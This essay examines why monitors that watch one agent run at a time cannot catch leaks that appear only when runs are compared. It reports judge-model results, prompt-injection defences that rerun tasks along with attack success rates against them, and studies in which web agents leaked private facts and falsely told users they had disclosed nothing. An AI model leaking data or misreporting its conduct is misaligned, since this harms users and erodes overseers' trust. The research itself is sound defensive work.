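*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes rules that can be checked on each run by itself from rules that apply to a set of runs, which it calls hyperproperties. One of its examples is a limit on how long a service takes to respond. Suppose three runs handle equally many requests, with average response times of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.6 seconds. The third run breaks a rule that every run must average less than one second, but the runs together satisfy a rule that the average over all runs must be less than one second, since that average is 0.9. If the first two runs had averaged 1.0 second each, the overall average would be 1.2 seconds, breaking the second rule even though the third run hadn't changed.

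The scheduling rule is also a hyperproperty. If two runs have the same task and the same free slots, they must offer the same slots. Pandey and colleagues write this for any two runs *a* and *b*:

if low(*a*) = low(*b*) and *D*(hi(*a*)) = *D*(hi(*b*)), then α(obs(*a*)) = α(obs(*b*)).

Here low is the task and other unrestricted inputs, and hi is the private context, which is the full calendar in this case. *D* keeps the part of hi that may influence the answer, which is whether each slot is free. obs is the agent's outgoing message, and α keeps the parts of it that matter, such as the slots offered, so that a different greeting doesn't count as a leak. Somebody has to choose *D* and α for every task. If α left out the slots, the rule would never detect the leak in the table.

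### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run breaks at a definite point and can't repair afterward. A spending limit is a safety property, and so is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A rule against leaking information isn't, because whether a run leaks depends partly on what happens in other possible runs. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule.

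Pandey and colleagues also prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any of these violations, however capable its model is. Their rule compares the slots offered in pairs of runs. A single run can only be compared with itself, and it always offers the same slots as itself, so every run complies when taken alone. Flagging any single run would therefore be a false alarm, so the monitor can't flag anything.

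The proof depends on defining a false alarm as any flag on a run that complies by itself. Suppose the assistant writes in its reasoning that it is choosing slot 11 because of the interview. Most operators would consider a flag on that run correct, but it is a false alarm under this definition because the run still complies by itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that single runs never contain useful evidence.

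A second proof in the paper avoids this weakness. Suppose one assistant tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11, and another offers slot 11 only when there is an interview. Either could offer slot 11 today. A monitor that sees only the task, the free slots and the offer must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one assistant.

The coin-tossing assistant leaks nothing, but it breaks the rule as written because two of its runs can differ by chance. A better rule for agents that vary at random is that the probability of each offer must be the same whatever the hidden reason.

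Under this version, adding a per-action check can create a leak. Suppose the operator of the coin-tossing assistant blocks slot 10 whenever it would leave the user no break after an interview. The assistant then always offers slot 11 after an interview, so a colleague who is offered slot 10 can infer that there was no interview. Blocking more runs can never violate a safety property, as Schneider points out, but it can violate a rule about leaks. An auditor's refusals reveal database values in much the same way.

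How much a monitor can learn from one run also varies. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a standard formula to set a limit on a monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violating runs it blocks and the share of compliant runs it lets through:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of the two kinds of run differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If a tenth of users have an interview, the leaking assistant offers slot 11 in 10% of runs and the coin-tossing one in 50%. TV is then 0.4, and a monitor that sees only one offer can be right at most 70% of the time. It reaches 70% by flagging every offer of slot 10, but this wrongly flags half of the coin-tosser's runs.

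### Running the task a second time

Xu tested whether AI models could detect that an assistant serving several customers had answered one customer with another's data. The two customers' values were equally plausible, so a single answer contained no clue. For the second run, Xu changed the other customer's data and asked the same question again. If the answer changes too, it must have depended on data it shouldn't have used. These are the monitors' average balanced accuracies:

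| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Imagining the second run didn't help. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, while random guessing among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. Most of the models were old, and the most capable included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models would probably compare two runs more reliably, but in this test they couldn't do better than 50% if they saw only one run.

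Some leaks are visible in a single run. If an assistant gives a blood type as a customer's delivery address, the answer is obviously wrong. A 20-line program caught every such case, but the nine AI monitors averaged 60.9%. When Xu told seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

Comparing runs also requires deciding which differences count. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer, and flagged 0.9% of clean traffic. Monitors set to flag any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere in the answer but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because the assistant reworded its answers at random.

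Detection takes more runs when the agent chooses randomly. The number needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the difference in probability that the monitor has to detect. If an interview makes the assistant 10 percentage points more likely to offer slot 11, detecting this takes on the order of 100 runs for each hidden reason. Detecting a one-point difference takes on the order of 10,000.

An operator will seldom find matching runs in ordinary use. A week with 40 bookable hours has about a trillion patterns of free and busy slots, and two runs are comparable only if their patterns agree. Even if two runs match, a monitor that handles them one after another could change only the second offer, because the first would already have gone out. It usually makes more sense to create the second run. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa,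 2025) describes general software monitors that compare a system's actual runs with ones the monitor constructs.

Some defences for agents already rerun the task, but to detect planted instructions rather than leaks. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request in the second run. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the request can't have caused it, so a planted instruction probably did. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the request, weakens any instructions in outside content, and flags any tool call the agent no longer makes. This stopped every fixed attack in the paper's tests, but it reduced the agent's usefulness by about 3% and roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent using Gemini 2.5.

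An operator could adapt these designs to detect leaks by changing the reason for a busy slot in the second run. A second run seems practical for a consequential message, but detecting small differences in probability seems impractical because it takes hundreds of runs.

### Detecting the leak or preventing it

Pandey and colleagues conclude that an operator who wants to detect these violations has three options. The operator can monitor single runs and accept false alarms, for example by flagging every message sent after the agent has read private context. The operator can also test the agent offline, with many runs that differ only in that context, or compare runs while the agent is working.

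They also describe how the operator can prevent the leak by giving the part of the system that writes the offer a calendar showing only which slots are free. The hidden reason then can't influence the offer. This takes an extra run and prevents the assistant from using the reason to help the user. An assistant that knew about the interview might sensibly have left the user an hour to recover.

If an operator can cleanly remove the private context, prevention seems better than live comparison. A monitor could run the assistant on the stripped calendar and check whether the offer changes, but the operator could simply send the offer from that run, which can't leak the reason. Comparison is more useful when the agent needs the private facts for its work and nobody can easily say which parts of the work should depend on them. Offline tests are useful in either case because they can show, before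 anyone relies on an agent, whether it tends to leak.

### Tests on judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues produced the two scheduling runs with AL-SYNTH, a program that searches a simplified model of a workflow for the shortest way to pass every local check and still break the overall policy. AL-SYNTH uses no language model, and an exhaustive search of the same small workflows gave the same results.

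Nine AI models then judged the runs one step at a time in June 2026. Each model completed 30 trials, three for each of ten versions of the scenario. In a separate test, the same models received both runs together.

| Judge | Trials in which it blocked a step of the violating runs | Trials in which it blocked a step of harmless runs | Violations caught when shown both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B | 0 of 30 each | 0 of 30 each | 30 of 30 each |
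| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

All nine judges blocked an openly forbidden step, forwarding information to an outsider, in all 30 trials, so they weren't approving everything. Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked a harmless run.

The last column has no matching control, because Pandey and colleagues report no trials in which a model compared two harmless runs. The comparison's false-alarm rate is therefore unknown. Judging by Xu's 75.7%, it could be high if the runs also differ in wording.

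The study also rated six existing safeguards against eight kinds of violation. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of them, CaMeL covered five, and FIDES and another labelling system each covered seven. None of the six safeguards compares runs, and all of them missed the kind of violation that appears only between runs. The ratings are based on published designs, not on tests of the systems. Bugs might make the real software do worse, but the theorem shows that a safeguard that sees one run at a time can't catch violations between runs without false alarms. The survey didn't include MELON or AttriGuard.

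Another experiment set a limit on how much calendar information an agent could disclose in total. A monitor can enforce this limit within one run by keeping count. An agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs with no guard, in 20 of 60 with a guard that checked each action against the task's purpose, and in none of 60 with a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure. The cumulative guard also blocked none of the 120 harmless runs in two control tests. A second agent, using Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

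None of this shows how often agents leak through their choices. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scheduling task 80 times with the same free slots, and only the hidden reason changed. No leak was found, but with 80 runs the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak. When they read the messages, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted a chance difference in wording as a leak. The first version of Xu's benchmark had a similar problem. Two AI judges had approved it, but the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could do better than chance by always picking the larger or later value. An operator who compares runs should therefore read some of the flagged pairs before concluding that an agent leaks.

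Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, found far more leakage among agents that browse the web. An agent first read a private fact about its user on one website, then did a task on another that offered a general option and several specific ones. Although the user had told the agents not to reveal personal details to any website, they chose the option matching the private fact in 61.1% of sessions across six models. Agents that had read which trade union or other organisation the user belonged to, for example, usually registered the user for an event through that organisation, even though they could have continued without naming one. The researchers varied the fact and also ran sessions in which the agent hadn't learned it, to separate leaks from fixed preferences.

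The tasks may explain part of the difference. The two free slots were equally good, so the assistant had no reason to consult the hidden fact, whereas a user's membership makes one registration option look more relevant. A monitor that knew about the membership could notice the match in a single session, though it would also raise some false alarms. It couldn't rely on the agent's own account. When agents had noted in memory that they must not share the fact, they still revealed it in 56.7% of sessions. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

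All these experiments used synthetic tasks, and AL-SYNTH's workflows were small enough to search exhaustively. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiments, but nobody has yet measured how common such leaks are when agents do real work with many tools.

### The same comparison in older fields

Inference control used this kind of rule long before it was applied to agents. Differential privacy also compares two cases, databases that differ in one person's record, but it allows a small difference between the answers, while the scheduling rule allows none. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 half the time after an ordinary meeting and 55% of the time after an interview. This violates even the version of the rule for random agents, but the privacy loss is only about 0.1 per offer. An operator might accept that loss for one meeting but not for fifty, because the losses add up.

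Designers prove differential privacy from how the database produces its answers, not by checking the answers for leaks. Withholding the reasons from the scheduling assistant gives a similar guarantee. Simulatable auditing is a closer parallel to this case, because the auditor must make the same decision whatever the hidden data are.

When the National Security Agency declined to say whether it had intercepted protesters' messages, the refusal could protect the secret only if the agency would have given the same reply either way.

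The aggregation rule for cash can't express such a requirement, because its total depends only on what the customer did, not on what the customer would have done in other circumstances. No running total of offers would distinguish slot 10 from slot 11 either.

The structuring offence comes closer because it depends on why the customer split the money. A natural test is whether the customer would have split it without the reporting requirement. A court has to infer the answer from evidence, but an operator can see what an agent would have done by rerunning its order under a different spending limit.
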